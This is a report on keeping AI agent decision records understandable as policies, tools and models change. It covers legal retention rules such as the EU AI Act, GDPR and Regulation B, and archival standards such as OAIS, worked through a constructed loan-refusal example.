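# Keeping AI agent decision records meaningful as policies and models change

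## What an agent decision record is and how it loses its meaning

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, together with the software that runs it. Some of those actions decide a matter for somebody, such as approving a refund or declining a loan. A decision record is the evidence kept of one such decision. It covers what the agent decided, the information it used, the rules that applied, the system it was part of, and whose authority it acted on.

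People mostly open these records when someone questions a decision, which may be months or years later. By then the organisation may have changed its rules, the model's developer may have withdrawn it, and suppliers may have rewritten the tools. A reader can then be unable to work out what happened, even if the record is fully intact.

### How an agent reaches a decision

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the tool calls in the model's output and usually writes the log. The harness first sends a request to the company that hosts the model. The model returns either text or a call to a tool, such as a database query. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends another request. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. *Hidden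 in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for coding agents, and other kinds of agents follow much the same pattern.

Each request includes standing instructions and tool definitions as well as the question at hand. A tool definition gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it accepts. An agent that applies rules also needs a policy, which is the rules themselves, whether they are written in a prose document, the agent's instructions or program code. The agent also looks up data about the particular case. Some decisions need approval from a person or a separate software check before they take effect. Together these things form the context of the decision, which is everything outside the output that a reader needs to understand it.

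Paixão and colleagues intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In the latest release of each agent, the user's text made up less than 0.1% of the request. The test prompt was only 21 characters long, so a real user's share would be larger, but the rest of the request ran to tens of thousands of characters. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tool definitions took up 77% of the request and the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, took up 13%. A record of only the user's question and the system prompt would therefore omit most of what the model received.

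The labels inside a request can also mislead. Each message has a role, such as "user" or "assistant", meant to identify its author. Two of the five agents put their own text in messages labeled as the user's, and sometimes insert a short thank-you, labeled as the model's, that the model never produced. Someone who later relies on these labels will attribute that text to the wrong author.

### Parts that change on their own schedules

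Different people control these parts, and they do not coordinate. tianpan.co's *Reproducing an AI Decision Eighteen Months Later* describes a disputed loan, much like the one below, in which each input changes on its own schedule.

Instructions change often. Paixão and colleagues examined 1,867 steps from one release to the next and found that 29% altered an instruction or a tool definition, not counting changes to dates and version numbers. The changes came in bursts. One release of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, and the next day's release put them back. An investigator who knew the month of a decision but not the exact release could therefore easily reconstruct the wrong request. The investigator also can't count on finding the reason for an edit. In the four agents with public source code, developers explained the specific change to the instructions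 or tools in only 48% of the cases the team examined.

Organisations that deploy an agent add their own instructions, and they keep editing those too. *Agent READMEs* (2025) studied the instruction files that software teams write for coding agents, and sampled 100 edits made after a team had adopted such a file. In 92 of those edits, the team added, corrected or deleted a substantive instruction. Software teams work fast, so a lender's agent may well change more slowly, but neither study covered one.

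Tools often belong to another company. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a program called a server offers tools to any agent that connects. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) traces the version histories of 515 such servers and catalogues the changes their developers make. Developers rewrite descriptions, add optional parameters, make optional parameters required, replace tools with new implementations, and remove tools.

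Recording a tool's version number helps, but does not by itself establish what the tool did on a given day. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks, holding the version fixed. Seven tools responded differently than before, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that a tool's behavior can change within a version.

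The model's provider decides how long the model stays in service. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to *Model deprecations*, its public list of retirement dates. OpenAI normally gives six months' notice for generally available models and sometimes as little as two weeks for previews. The organisation controls its own policy and amends it for reasons unrelated to the agent.

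### Logs, decision records and audit trails

A log is a record of technical events that software writes automatically while a system runs. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly defines an audit log as a chronological record of system activities. An agent's log might show that the harness sent a request at 10:14, a tool returned a result two seconds later and the final answer followed. Engineers use such logs to find faults. Even a very detailed log can lack the text of the rule that the agent applied, because there was no technical reason for the harness to record it.

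ISO's *Information and documentation — Records management* (2016), an international standard, distinguishes records from other information by their role as evidence of business and their reliance on metadata, the accompanying information that preserves their context. By that test, a decision record differs in kind from a log. It covers one decision and includes the context that gives the events behind that decision their meaning. In a log, those events may be scattered among thousands of others.

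An audit trail is the linked, time-ordered set of decision records and change records that an auditor can follow. A change record might show that a rule moved from one version to the next, when it changed and who approved it. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, uses "audit trail" and "audit log" as synonyms and expects either to let a reviewer reconstruct a transaction from its inception to its final results. This report distinguishes the two terms because many chronological logs don't contain enough information to do that.

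The designer of a decision record must choose whether to store each item as a snapshot or a reference. A snapshot is a copy of the item as it was when the agent made the decision. A reference is a pointer, such as a name or version number, to an item stored elsewhere. References save space and avoid duplicate copies, but they work only if whoever stores the original keeps it and doesn't change it.

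### A constructed example

In a hypothetical case, a lender's agent declines an application for a 12,000-euro loan on 6 March 2026. The agent applies version 3 of the lender's rule C-12, which weighs repayments against income, and gets the applicant's income from an outside tool. The lender's system keeps a short entry with the date, the application number, the name of the model, an identifier for the instructions, the words "C-12 v3", a figure labelled "income" and the outcome, "declined". Anyone in the lender's credit department could have explained that entry at the time. The applicant disputes the decision in September 2027.

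| Part of the constructed decision | Who controls it | On 6 March 2026 | In September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule C-12 | The lender | Version 3 | Version 5 |
| The agent's instructions | The lender and the harness's developer | The text in use that day | Edited since |
| The model | The model's provider | In service | Retired |
| The field "income" | The income tool's supplier | One definition | A different definition |

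Nobody did anything improper in making these changes. They nevertheless damage the entry in four ways.

The text a record refers to may no longer exist. If the lender overwrote the old text when it adopted version 4, "C-12 v3" no longer leads to anything. The identifier for the instructions can fail in the same way. OpenAI, for example, let customers store prompts on its servers and call them by an identifier and a version number. In June 2026 it scheduled that service to shut down on 30 November and told customers to move the text into their own code. If a customer did not, a log that held only the identifier and version number would no longer lead to the instructions.

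The words in a record may have changed meaning since it was written. If one version of the income tool returns pay before tax and another returns pay after tax, the figure in the entry doesn't show which it is. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, document real cases of this. When an agent asks GitHub to create a repository and specifies only a name, version 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server creates a private repository, while version 1.3 creates a public one. Kim and Kang are concerned with calls that wait for approval while an operator switches versions, but a person reading an old log faces the same ambiguity. They also found tools whose behavior changed between versions while their descriptions stayed the same, so keeping the description would not always show what a call did.

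The decision may be impossible to run again. Replay, which means rerunning a past decision from its record, needs the original model to repeat all of it, and Anthropic states that requests to retired models fail. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in service on the date of the constructed decision and was retired on 30 November 2026. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 to end on 11 December 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, well before the dispute. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models, the numbers that make up a trained model, but does not currently offer those models to the public. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. The format of a request can also become invalid. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's interface rejects any request that sets the temperature, a parameter that controls how much randomness goes into the output.

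It may be impossible to show that the entry is true or complete, because the lender's own harness wrote it and the lender's staff could have edited it since. A record has integrity if no one has altered its entries, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry. An unaltered record can still be incomplete. If the agent queried the income tool twice and the harness kept only the second reply, the surviving entry is unaltered but misleading. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) ties trust in a record to who wrote it and who could change it. This is why some designs add a second writer, a party or component outside the harness that keeps its own account of the same events. The paper also classes some claims about an agent's conduct as undecidable, because if a required record is lost, an auditor may be unable to confirm or refute that the agent followed its policy.

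### The standard a record has to meet

A reasonable standard for a decision record is that someone who was not there can tell from it what the agent decided, under which rules, on what information and by what authority. Financial auditors have long worked to a similar standard. *AS 1215*, a rule from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, requires audit papers to contain enough for an experienced auditor with "no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, their results and the evidence. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Because the rule specifies an experienced auditor, the writer can assume a reader who knows auditing in general but nothing about this audit. The equivalent reader of the constructed loan record knows consumer lending but has never seen this lender's agent, its tools or its rulebook as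 they stood in March 2026.

To follow the decision, the reader needs the text of C-12 version 3, the definition of "income" that applied that day, the agent's instructions, the data it retrieved, and proof either that the lender had authorised it to decline such an application alone or that a named employee approved the refusal. The reader doesn't need to reproduce the output, so they can follow the decision even though the model is gone. A rerun could end in "declined" again without showing the rule or the authority behind the decision.

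Keeping a decision record also requires more than storing the output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a program change that looks finished, with passing tests and a short summary of the edits for the reviewer. The available record may still not establish whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest choices. A refusal letter in a lender's archive is similarly limited, since it proves only that a refusal went out.

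A record can meet the standard even if the decision was wrong. A reader with the full record of the constructed loan might conclude that the agent misapplied C-12 or misread the income figure. The reader could not have reached either conclusion from the short entry.

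## Finding out which records the law requires and for how long

Most of the laws that govern an agent's records address broader or older subjects, such as AI systems in general, personal data, consumer credit or government archives. An organisation therefore has to work out its duties from several rules, which differ in which records they cover, how long the organisation must keep them and when that period begins. Complying with all of these rules does not guarantee that a newcomer can follow a decision from the records, because most of them don't require that.

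### Working out the duties for a given agent

An organisation can work out most of its duties by answering five questions.

1. What does the agent decide, and about whom? An agent that assesses a person's credit falls under rules that don't touch an agent that books meeting rooms. Lenders, securities firms and public bodies all had record-keeping duties long before they had agents, and those duties still apply.
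2. What is the organisation's role? The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, who develops a system or has someone develop it and puts it into service under its own name, and to the deployer, who uses it. A lender that builds an agent for its own use on another company's model is likely to be both.
3. Does a person take part in the decision? The EU's data protection law gives people a right to an explanation when a decision about them rests solely on automated processing.
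4. When did the system enter service, and when did it make the decision? Some duties start in 2027 or 2028, and systems already in use may escape them.
5. What starts the retention period, and what suspends deletion? The period may run from the system's launch or from the day the applicant heard the outcome. An investigation or a lawsuit can oblige the organisation to keep material after the normal period ends.

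If several rules set minimum retention periods for the same record, the organisation has to keep it for the longest of those periods. Data protection law also limits how long the organisation may keep personal data, so keeping everything forever is not a safe default.

### Logs and documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, as Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's trade body, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

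Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring of the system after release, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in operation. A substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

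All three purposes concern how the system performs, not how to explain a decision to the person it affected, so a log could satisfy Article 12 and still omit the text of the rule that the agent applied. The article lists minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. Logs for these systems must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input data led to a match and who verified the result. Those contents are fairly close to a decision record, but credit systems have no equivalent list, so the provider decides what to log.

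Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles also require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which may be longer. Six months is hard to defend for a credit agent because people often dispute loans later than that.

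The duty covers only logs that the provider or deployer controls. A lender may control the harness's log but not the logs held by the model's host or the supplier of the income tool, so its duty doesn't cover those. Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so a bank's actual retention period may come from that law.

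Providers must keep documentation of the system for much longer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* gives the period as ten years from the date the system went on the market or into service. This covers the technical documentation, the description of the provider's quality management system, the EU declaration of conformity and any decisions from the outside bodies that assessed the system.

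The duties to keep the logs and the documentation can therefore end years apart. Suppose a provider puts a credit agent into service on 3 January 2028, and the agent declines someone on 3 February. If the general minimum applies, the provider and deployer may delete the log from 3 August 2028, but the provider must keep the documentation until January 2038, more than nine years longer. If they do delete the log, an investigator could still learn in detail how the system was supposed to work, but nothing about what it did in this case. The reverse can also happen, because the ten years run from the system's launch. If the agent were still running in 2039, the duty to keep its original documentation would have ended, even though its latest logs might be only weeks old.

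Enforcement can also come long after the minimum retention period for logs has ended. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems directly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says these include systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, which would cover an agent that a model developer sells under its own name. The Office can fine an operator for up to five years after an infringement and order it to retain any data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. Such an order can't recover logs that the operator has already deleted and may have wanted for its own defence.

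### When the AI Act's duties start

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed three sections of the Act, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the omnibus as in force. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. The legislators attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

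If a high-risk system entered service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

It is unclear how much an agent has to change to meet that test. Editing one instruction probably isn't enough. Moving the agent to a new model because the old one has been retired is much more likely to be enough, and few agents could avoid that for long. An organisation that plans to rely on this exemption should keep dated records of its changes, because it would need them to show that the exemption still held.

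### Draft standards for logging

Article 12 leaves many decisions to the provider, and technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. On 28 May 2026, CEN, a European standards body, opened a draft standard called *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) for comment among its national members. CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties begin for credit systems. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

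The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to use the automatic logs to reconstruct a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A decision record must also let someone reconstruct past events, but for a different reader with a different question. A declined applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan. Verifying the system's version and purpose may not reveal the reason, because an agent can run exactly as released, within its intended purpose, while applying the lender's rule to the wrong income figure.

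The draft goes further than the six-month minimum for keeping logs. For each hazardous situation it has identified, the provider must assess whether the resulting harm would be irreversible. If so, it must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, which may be economic or intangible. This suits automated decisions, because a person can learn of a refusal immediately and discover only much later that it rested on a mistake. The effect on lending is uncertain, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the harm is irreversible. A lender can reopen an application, but the applicant may already have lost the purchase the loan was for.

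The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a missing approval counts as something to record. Its definition of "integrity" follows an earlier ISO definition and covers both accuracy and completeness. A claim that a log has integrity under this standard therefore means that nothing is missing and that nobody has altered the entries.

The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which describes common logging capabilities and an information model to be used with a risk management system. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard provides the technical basis and the European one connects it to the Act. Smith reported in early June 2026 that 24970 had just reached its final draft. The German standards body's project entry, DIN's *Artificial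 intelligence* (2026), dates the international text 2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. A supplier that advertises compliance with either standard should therefore specify which draft it means.

### Explaining an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many agents. It requires the organisation responsible for processing personal data (the controller) to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in its preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

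The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this duty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet's answer included a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment had treated CK as not creditworthy. The Austrian court that referred the case took this as a sign that the information was wrong, and asked what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

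The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must enable the person to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which data the controller used and how. It could also be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

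Because of the words "actually applied", a controller that has amended its rules since the decision can't rely on its current rulebook. It needs the rules that were in force at the time, the personal data as the system received them, and enough of the procedure to connect the two. To say what difference a higher income would have made, it also needs a way to work out the alternative result. A clerk can calculate that from the old text if the rule is a fixed formula, but if a language model weighed the facts, the controller may have to run the model again. The model's stated reasons may not be a reliable substitute for rerunning it.

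An expert whom the Austrian court appointed gave a more detailed list of what CK should receive:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that each factor received in CK's case
- the ranges of data that receive the same value

For verification, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's. The Court did not turn the expert's view of the minimum into a general requirement, but that view is still a useful guide to what a controller should keep. A controller that claims some of the information is a trade secret or includes other people's protected data must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The controller's files therefore have to contain more than the short explanation it sends to the applicant.

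Lawyers disagree about how much applicants gained. The legal commentary *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory because it excludes in-depth technical disclosure and adds a burdensome balancing procedure. Radtke's *Right to explanation* is more positive and considers describing how different data would have changed the outcome an effective way to explain opaque systems. They disagree mainly about what the applicant gets to see. On either view, the controller needs the underlying material, because neither the applicant nor a court could check the explanation without it.

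The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for this right. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but its proposals were still under negotiation when the changes to the AI Act took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86* of the AI Act, a person can also ask the deployer of certain high-risk systems to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Radtke argues that the Court's reading of the GDPR leaves Article 86 a limited role, mainly in explaining the part the AI system played. However, the article doesn't require the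 decision to be fully automated, so it might help an applicant if an employee signed the refusal on an agent's advice.

The postponement doesn't extend to Article 86, so the article applies from 2 August 2026, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended text, gives as the Act's general start date. But the article depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules defining that category don't apply to credit systems until December 2027. The exemption for older systems may also exclude many agents. An applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

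### US credit and securities rules

Regulation B, which implements the US law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender to keep an application file for 25 months after it notifies the applicant of the outcome, or 12 months for most business loans (*§ 1002.12 Record retention*, published by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator). The file includes the application, any other recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice of the outcome, the specific reasons for a refusal, and any written allegation by the applicant that the lender broke the law. If the lender learns that it is under investigation, or receives notice of a lawsuit under the anti-discrimination law, it must keep the file until the matter ends. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended in July 2026, still covers the section.

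For an agent, "information used in evaluating the application" is the most important part. On a plain reading, it covers data the agent fetched through a tool, so a lender should keep the income tool's output along with the application form. It doesn't clearly cover the rule the agent applied to that data. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, allows a lender that enters items from an application into a computer and decides "mechanically" on those items alone to comply by keeping the information it entered. The comment doesn't mention the version of the software or of the lending criteria.

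That allowance makes sense for a simple scoring program whose formula is available elsewhere. It is much less adequate for an agent, whose result depends on more than the data entered. Regulation B does require a lender to keep, for 25 months, the list of criteria it used to select people for unsolicited credit offers. A lender could therefore be clearly required to keep those criteria but less clearly required to keep the rule it used to reject an applicant.

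Securities brokers face longer periods and stricter rules on storage. An older edition of Rule 17a-4, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (2012), requires brokers to keep one main class of records for six years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Since 2023, brokers have been able to use either storage that no one can overwrite or erase, or a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped history of changes, according to *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide from the US securities regulator, the SEC. The history must show every modification and deletion, when each happened and, where applicable, who made it, and must allow the original to be re-created.

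The SEC calls this history an audit trail, but it covers only changes to stored records. A broker could keep a complete history of an entry that reads "C-12 v3" without storing the text of C-12. The rule is more helpful on outside suppliers. A cloud company that holds a broker's records can use a simplified undertaking only if the broker can access the records without the company's help. An organisation whose agent logs are held by a software supplier could adopt the same test voluntarily, since it may need those logs after the contract ends.

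Financial firms elsewhere need to check their own supervisors' rules, such as the EU's requirements for algorithmic trading or the model risk guideline (E-23) from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI.

### Records of US government agencies

The Federal Records Act requires US federal agencies to document their decisions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (21 August 2026) explains how the Act applies to AI. An agency may dispose of a federal record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, but it can delete other material without one. Whether an agency needs a schedule to delete a log therefore depends on whether the log counts as a record.

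A log is not a federal record just because an agency keeps it. The National Archives uses "audit trail" to mean a log of a person's queries and an AI system's results. In one of its scenarios, an employee leaves the audit trail on while she explores topics for a paper, then changes her subject and never uses or shares the results. That log is probably not a federal record. In another, an agency routinely logs all staff activity on its AI platform, and its security department later extracts one employee's log for a misconduct investigation, which makes the extracted log a record. To decide whether material is a record, agencies should consider whether they relied on it to make a decision, shared it, integrated it into their systems or need it to meet a legal obligation.

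The memo lists five common uses of AI: research, summarising, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising documents. It does not mention agents that decide cases, but the same factors would apply to them. If an agency relied on an agent's output to refuse a benefit, that output would very likely be a record. The status of the material behind it is less certain. The memo allows an agency to destroy an "intermediary" record, one used in creating a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An official could classify an agent's tool replies as intermediary and delete them once the refusal letter is ready, leaving the letter without its context.

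Other parts of the memo weigh against doing so. Agencies' retention policies must protect the rights of people affected by government actions and allow proper scrutiny. The memo also suggests that an agency might require staff to save the prompts they used to search for documents under a freedom of information request, because the agency may later have to show how it searched. The same reasoning supports keeping the inputs to an agent's decision.

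Under the memo, commercial products such as ChatGPT are not federal records unless the agency significantly modifies them, while algorithms, models and code written by or for the agency probably are. An agency could therefore have to preserve its own harness and any policy it has written as code, but not the commercial model underneath.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What the organisation must keep | Minimum period | Start date |
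|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of a high-risk system that are under its control | Six months; financial institutions keep them with their financial-law documentation | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical, quality management and conformity documents | Ten years from the system's launch | Same dates |
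| AI Act, Article 86 | In effect, enough to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | 2 August 2026 formally; doubtful in practice before December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | In effect, enough to explain the procedure and principles actually applied | No fixed period | May 2018 |
| US Regulation B | The application, information used, notice, reasons and any complaint | 25 months from notice; 12 for most business credit | In force |
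| US SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers' required records, in write-once storage or with a full change history | Six years for one main class | In force; change-history option since 2023 |
| US Federal Records Act | Material that an agency uses in official business | Set by the disposal schedule | In force; AI guidance from August 2026 |

Articles 86 and 15 give a person a right to an explanation but don't mention storage, so their entries describe what an organisation would need in order to give one.

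### The constructed loan under these rules

In the constructed example, the AI Act's duties on logs and documentation applied neither when the agent declined the loan on 6 March 2026 nor when the applicant disputed it in September 2027. Under the original timetable they would have begun in August 2026, after the decision but more than a year before the dispute. Even if the duty to keep logs had covered this decision, the general minimum retention period would have ended on 6 September 2026. The lender could then have deleted the log a year before the dispute, unless financial law or the system's purpose required keeping it longer.

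The GDPR applied throughout. If the agent made the decision alone, the applicant can ask for the procedure and principles that the lender actually applied, which the lender's short entry doesn't contain. If the lender explains the refusal using version 5 of C-12 and today's definition of income, it risks repeating Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of giving an explanation that doesn't fit the decision.

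The lender might answer that an employee reviewed the refusal, so the decision was not solely automated. The entry doesn't show who approved the decision, so it can't support that argument. The lender therefore needs a full record for its own protection as much as the applicant does.

A US lender in the same position would still have a file. If it notified the applicant on 6 March 2026, Regulation B would require it to keep the application, the income figure and the stated reasons until 6 April 2028. If the loan had been ordinary business credit, the 12-month retention period would have ended in March 2027, before the dispute. The regulation doesn't clearly require the lender to keep the text of C-12 in either case.

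The lender can close most of these gaps by setting its own retention period. A sensible period would start on the date of the notice and last at least as long as an applicant can bring a claim under national law, and the lender would suspend deletion once a complaint arrives. Shared items need a separate calculation because thousands of decisions may depend on one version of a rule. If the lender applied version 3 of C-12 until 30 June 2026 and chose a 25-month period, it would have to keep that text until at least 30 July 2028, well after it could delete the file on the March application.

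## What archival and provenance standards say a record needs

The laws on AI and credit let organisations decide most of what their decision records contain. Archivists can supply much of the detail, because they have spent decades keeping digital files understandable after the original systems are gone. Most of their standards predate AI agents, and some use the same word in different senses, but they translate into fairly specific requirements.

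### The four qualities of a record

ISO 15489, the international records management standard, gives an authoritative record four qualities: authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability.

A record is authentic if someone can prove that it is what it purports to be, and that the stated person or system created it at the stated time. In the constructed loan example, the lender would have to show that its agent, not an employee or a later program, produced the word "declined" on 6 March 2026. The record must therefore identify the system that produced it and include a date that an outsider can check.

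A reliable record gives a full and accurate account of what happened. Under the standard, someone with direct knowledge, or a system in routine use, should create it at the time or soon afterwards. Even an honest summary that the lender's staff wrote in September 2027 would meet these criteria poorly, so the lender has to capture the record while the agent is working.

Integrity in ISO 15489 covers completeness as well as freedom from alteration, so an auditor has to check for both.

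A record is usable if people can find, open and interpret it within a reasonable time. People can find and open the lender's short entry in that time, but they can't interpret it.

*AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (Duranti, 2025) gives a similar list but counts accuracy as a separate quality. This separation is useful for agents because a harness can faithfully record an income figure that was already wrong when it arrived.

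### Links to the activity and to other records

*The Archival Bond* (Duranti, 1997) defines the archival bond as the network of relationships between a record and the others in the same group of files. The bond forms when an organisation sets a document aside among its files, and a document without it does not count as a record. The concept is one of the ideas behind InterPARES, an international research programme on digital records that Duranti leads.

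In paper files, the physical arrangement of the records shows the bond between them. A refusal sits in a folder between the application and the letter to the applicant, and anyone who opens the folder can see how they relate. Digital files have no such folder unless someone makes one, so Duranti (2010) argues in *Diplomatics* that the bond must be explicit in the metadata.

This matters for the constructed loan because its pieces are probably in four places: the application in the loan system, the income reply in the harness's log, the rule in a document store and the letter in the mail system. Even if all four survived intact, the lender couldn't show that they belong together without a recorded link. At a minimum, each piece needs the same decision identifier and a record of how it relates to the others, such as which tool reply went into which request to the model. Matching the pieces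 by timestamp instead is unreliable when an agent handles hundreds of applications at once.

The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *archival bond*, which traces the concept to a 1939 article by the Italian archivist Giorgio Cencetti, cites a critic who called the bond "shaky at best" online because the order of digital objects can change. This is a good objection to relying on a record's position, since an engineer can sort the same log by time, tool or customer and get three different sequences. Links written into the metadata stay the same however the log is sorted, so the objection mostly strengthens the case for recording them.

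### What an archive stores with each item

The Open Archival Information System (OAIS) is a reference model for organisations that have to keep information usable over the long term. According to Dublin Core, space agencies began work on it in the early 1990s, with broad input from archives and libraries. The current, third edition is ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), or ISO 14721:2025, which replaced the 2012 edition. The space agencies' standards committee had published a draft of it for review, CCSDS's *Reference Model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS)* (2020), and this section uses that draft to describe the model's parts.

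In the ISO model, "long term" means long enough for changes in technology, or in what readers know, to become a concern, rather than a fixed number of years. Eighteen months is long term by that measure if the rule, the AI model and the tool have all changed. ISO also recommends its model to organisations that hold information only temporarily, because some of that information is likely to need keeping for longer. This applies to a lender that deletes its logs after six months.

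The central idea is the information package, which binds the data to everything a later reader needs.

| Part of the package | What it does | In the constructed loan record |
|---|---|---|
| Content data object | Holds the data that the archive set out to preserve | The agent's requests, the income tool's reply and the result |
| Representation information | Turns the data back into meaning | The definition of "income"; the text behind "C-12 v3" |
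| Provenance information | Gives the data's origin, changes and custody | The harness wrote the entry; the records team later took it over |
| Context information | Explains why the data exists and how it relates to other items | The application it answers and the letter that followed |
| Reference information | Identifies the data uniquely | A decision number |
| Fixity information | Reveals undocumented changes | A checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does |
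| Access rights information | Sets the terms of access and use | Which parts the applicant, the staff and a court may see |
| Packaging information | Shows how the parts fit together and how to extract them | A list of the files and the role of each |
| Descriptive information | Lets people find the package | Searchable date, product and rule version |

In OAIS, "context information" is narrower than context in the broad sense of everything outside the output. The rule, the tool definitions and the instructions are all context in the broad sense, but some of them count as representation information in an OAIS package. The lender could also package C-12 separately as content, because CCSDS allows any item of information to be content.

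The package takes three forms. The producer submits one version, the archive completes it and preserves the result, and a reader receives a version made for their request. For agent records, the producer is the agent's harness, and the archive will often have to add definitions missing from its submissions. Separating the preserved version from the one sent out also suits the law on automated decisions, because a lender can use the same preserved package to send the applicant a short explanation and give a court a much fuller file.

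Often, one organisation both produces and archives its records. CCSDS warns that preservation may then conflict with producing results quickly, and asks designers to document how they settled the conflict. For an agent, this would mean writing down which inputs the harness drops to save time or money, and why.

### Why a record needs more explanation as it ages

Representation information is the part of OAIS that agent logs most often lack. If the example entry contains "income: 2450", its structural part identifies this as a decimal number in a particular field, and its semantic part identifies it as a monthly amount in euros, after tax, averaged over the previous three months. Without the semantic part, a reader can open the file but can't tell whether 2,450 is a high or low income.

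The information that explains a record needs explaining too. If the definition of "income" refers to the supplier's glossary, the reader also needs the edition of that glossary in use when the decision was made. CCSDS calls these linked explanations a network of representation information. The network could grow forever, so the archive stops at what its readers already know. To decide where to stop, it has to name a "designated community", the group that should be able to understand the material, and work out what that group's members know. For the constructed loan, the group might be specialists in consumer credit who have never worked for this lender.

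That group must be able to understand the information without special resources that are not widely available, and CCSDS expressly counts named individuals as such resources. Many organisations would fail this requirement today. If the lender plans to explain C-12 by phoning the analyst who drafted it, the record depends on the analyst's memory, goodwill and continued employment.

What readers know changes over time, even if the data doesn't. In March 2026, every credit officer at the lender knows that the income tool returns pay after tax, so the entry needs no note. Suppose the supplier switches to pay before tax in 2027. An officer hired that autumn knows only the new meaning and will misread the old figure without realizing it. This is worse than forgetting what the field means, because a reader who didn't know would look it up. By the mid-2030s, readers may also need an explanation of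 what a tool call was.

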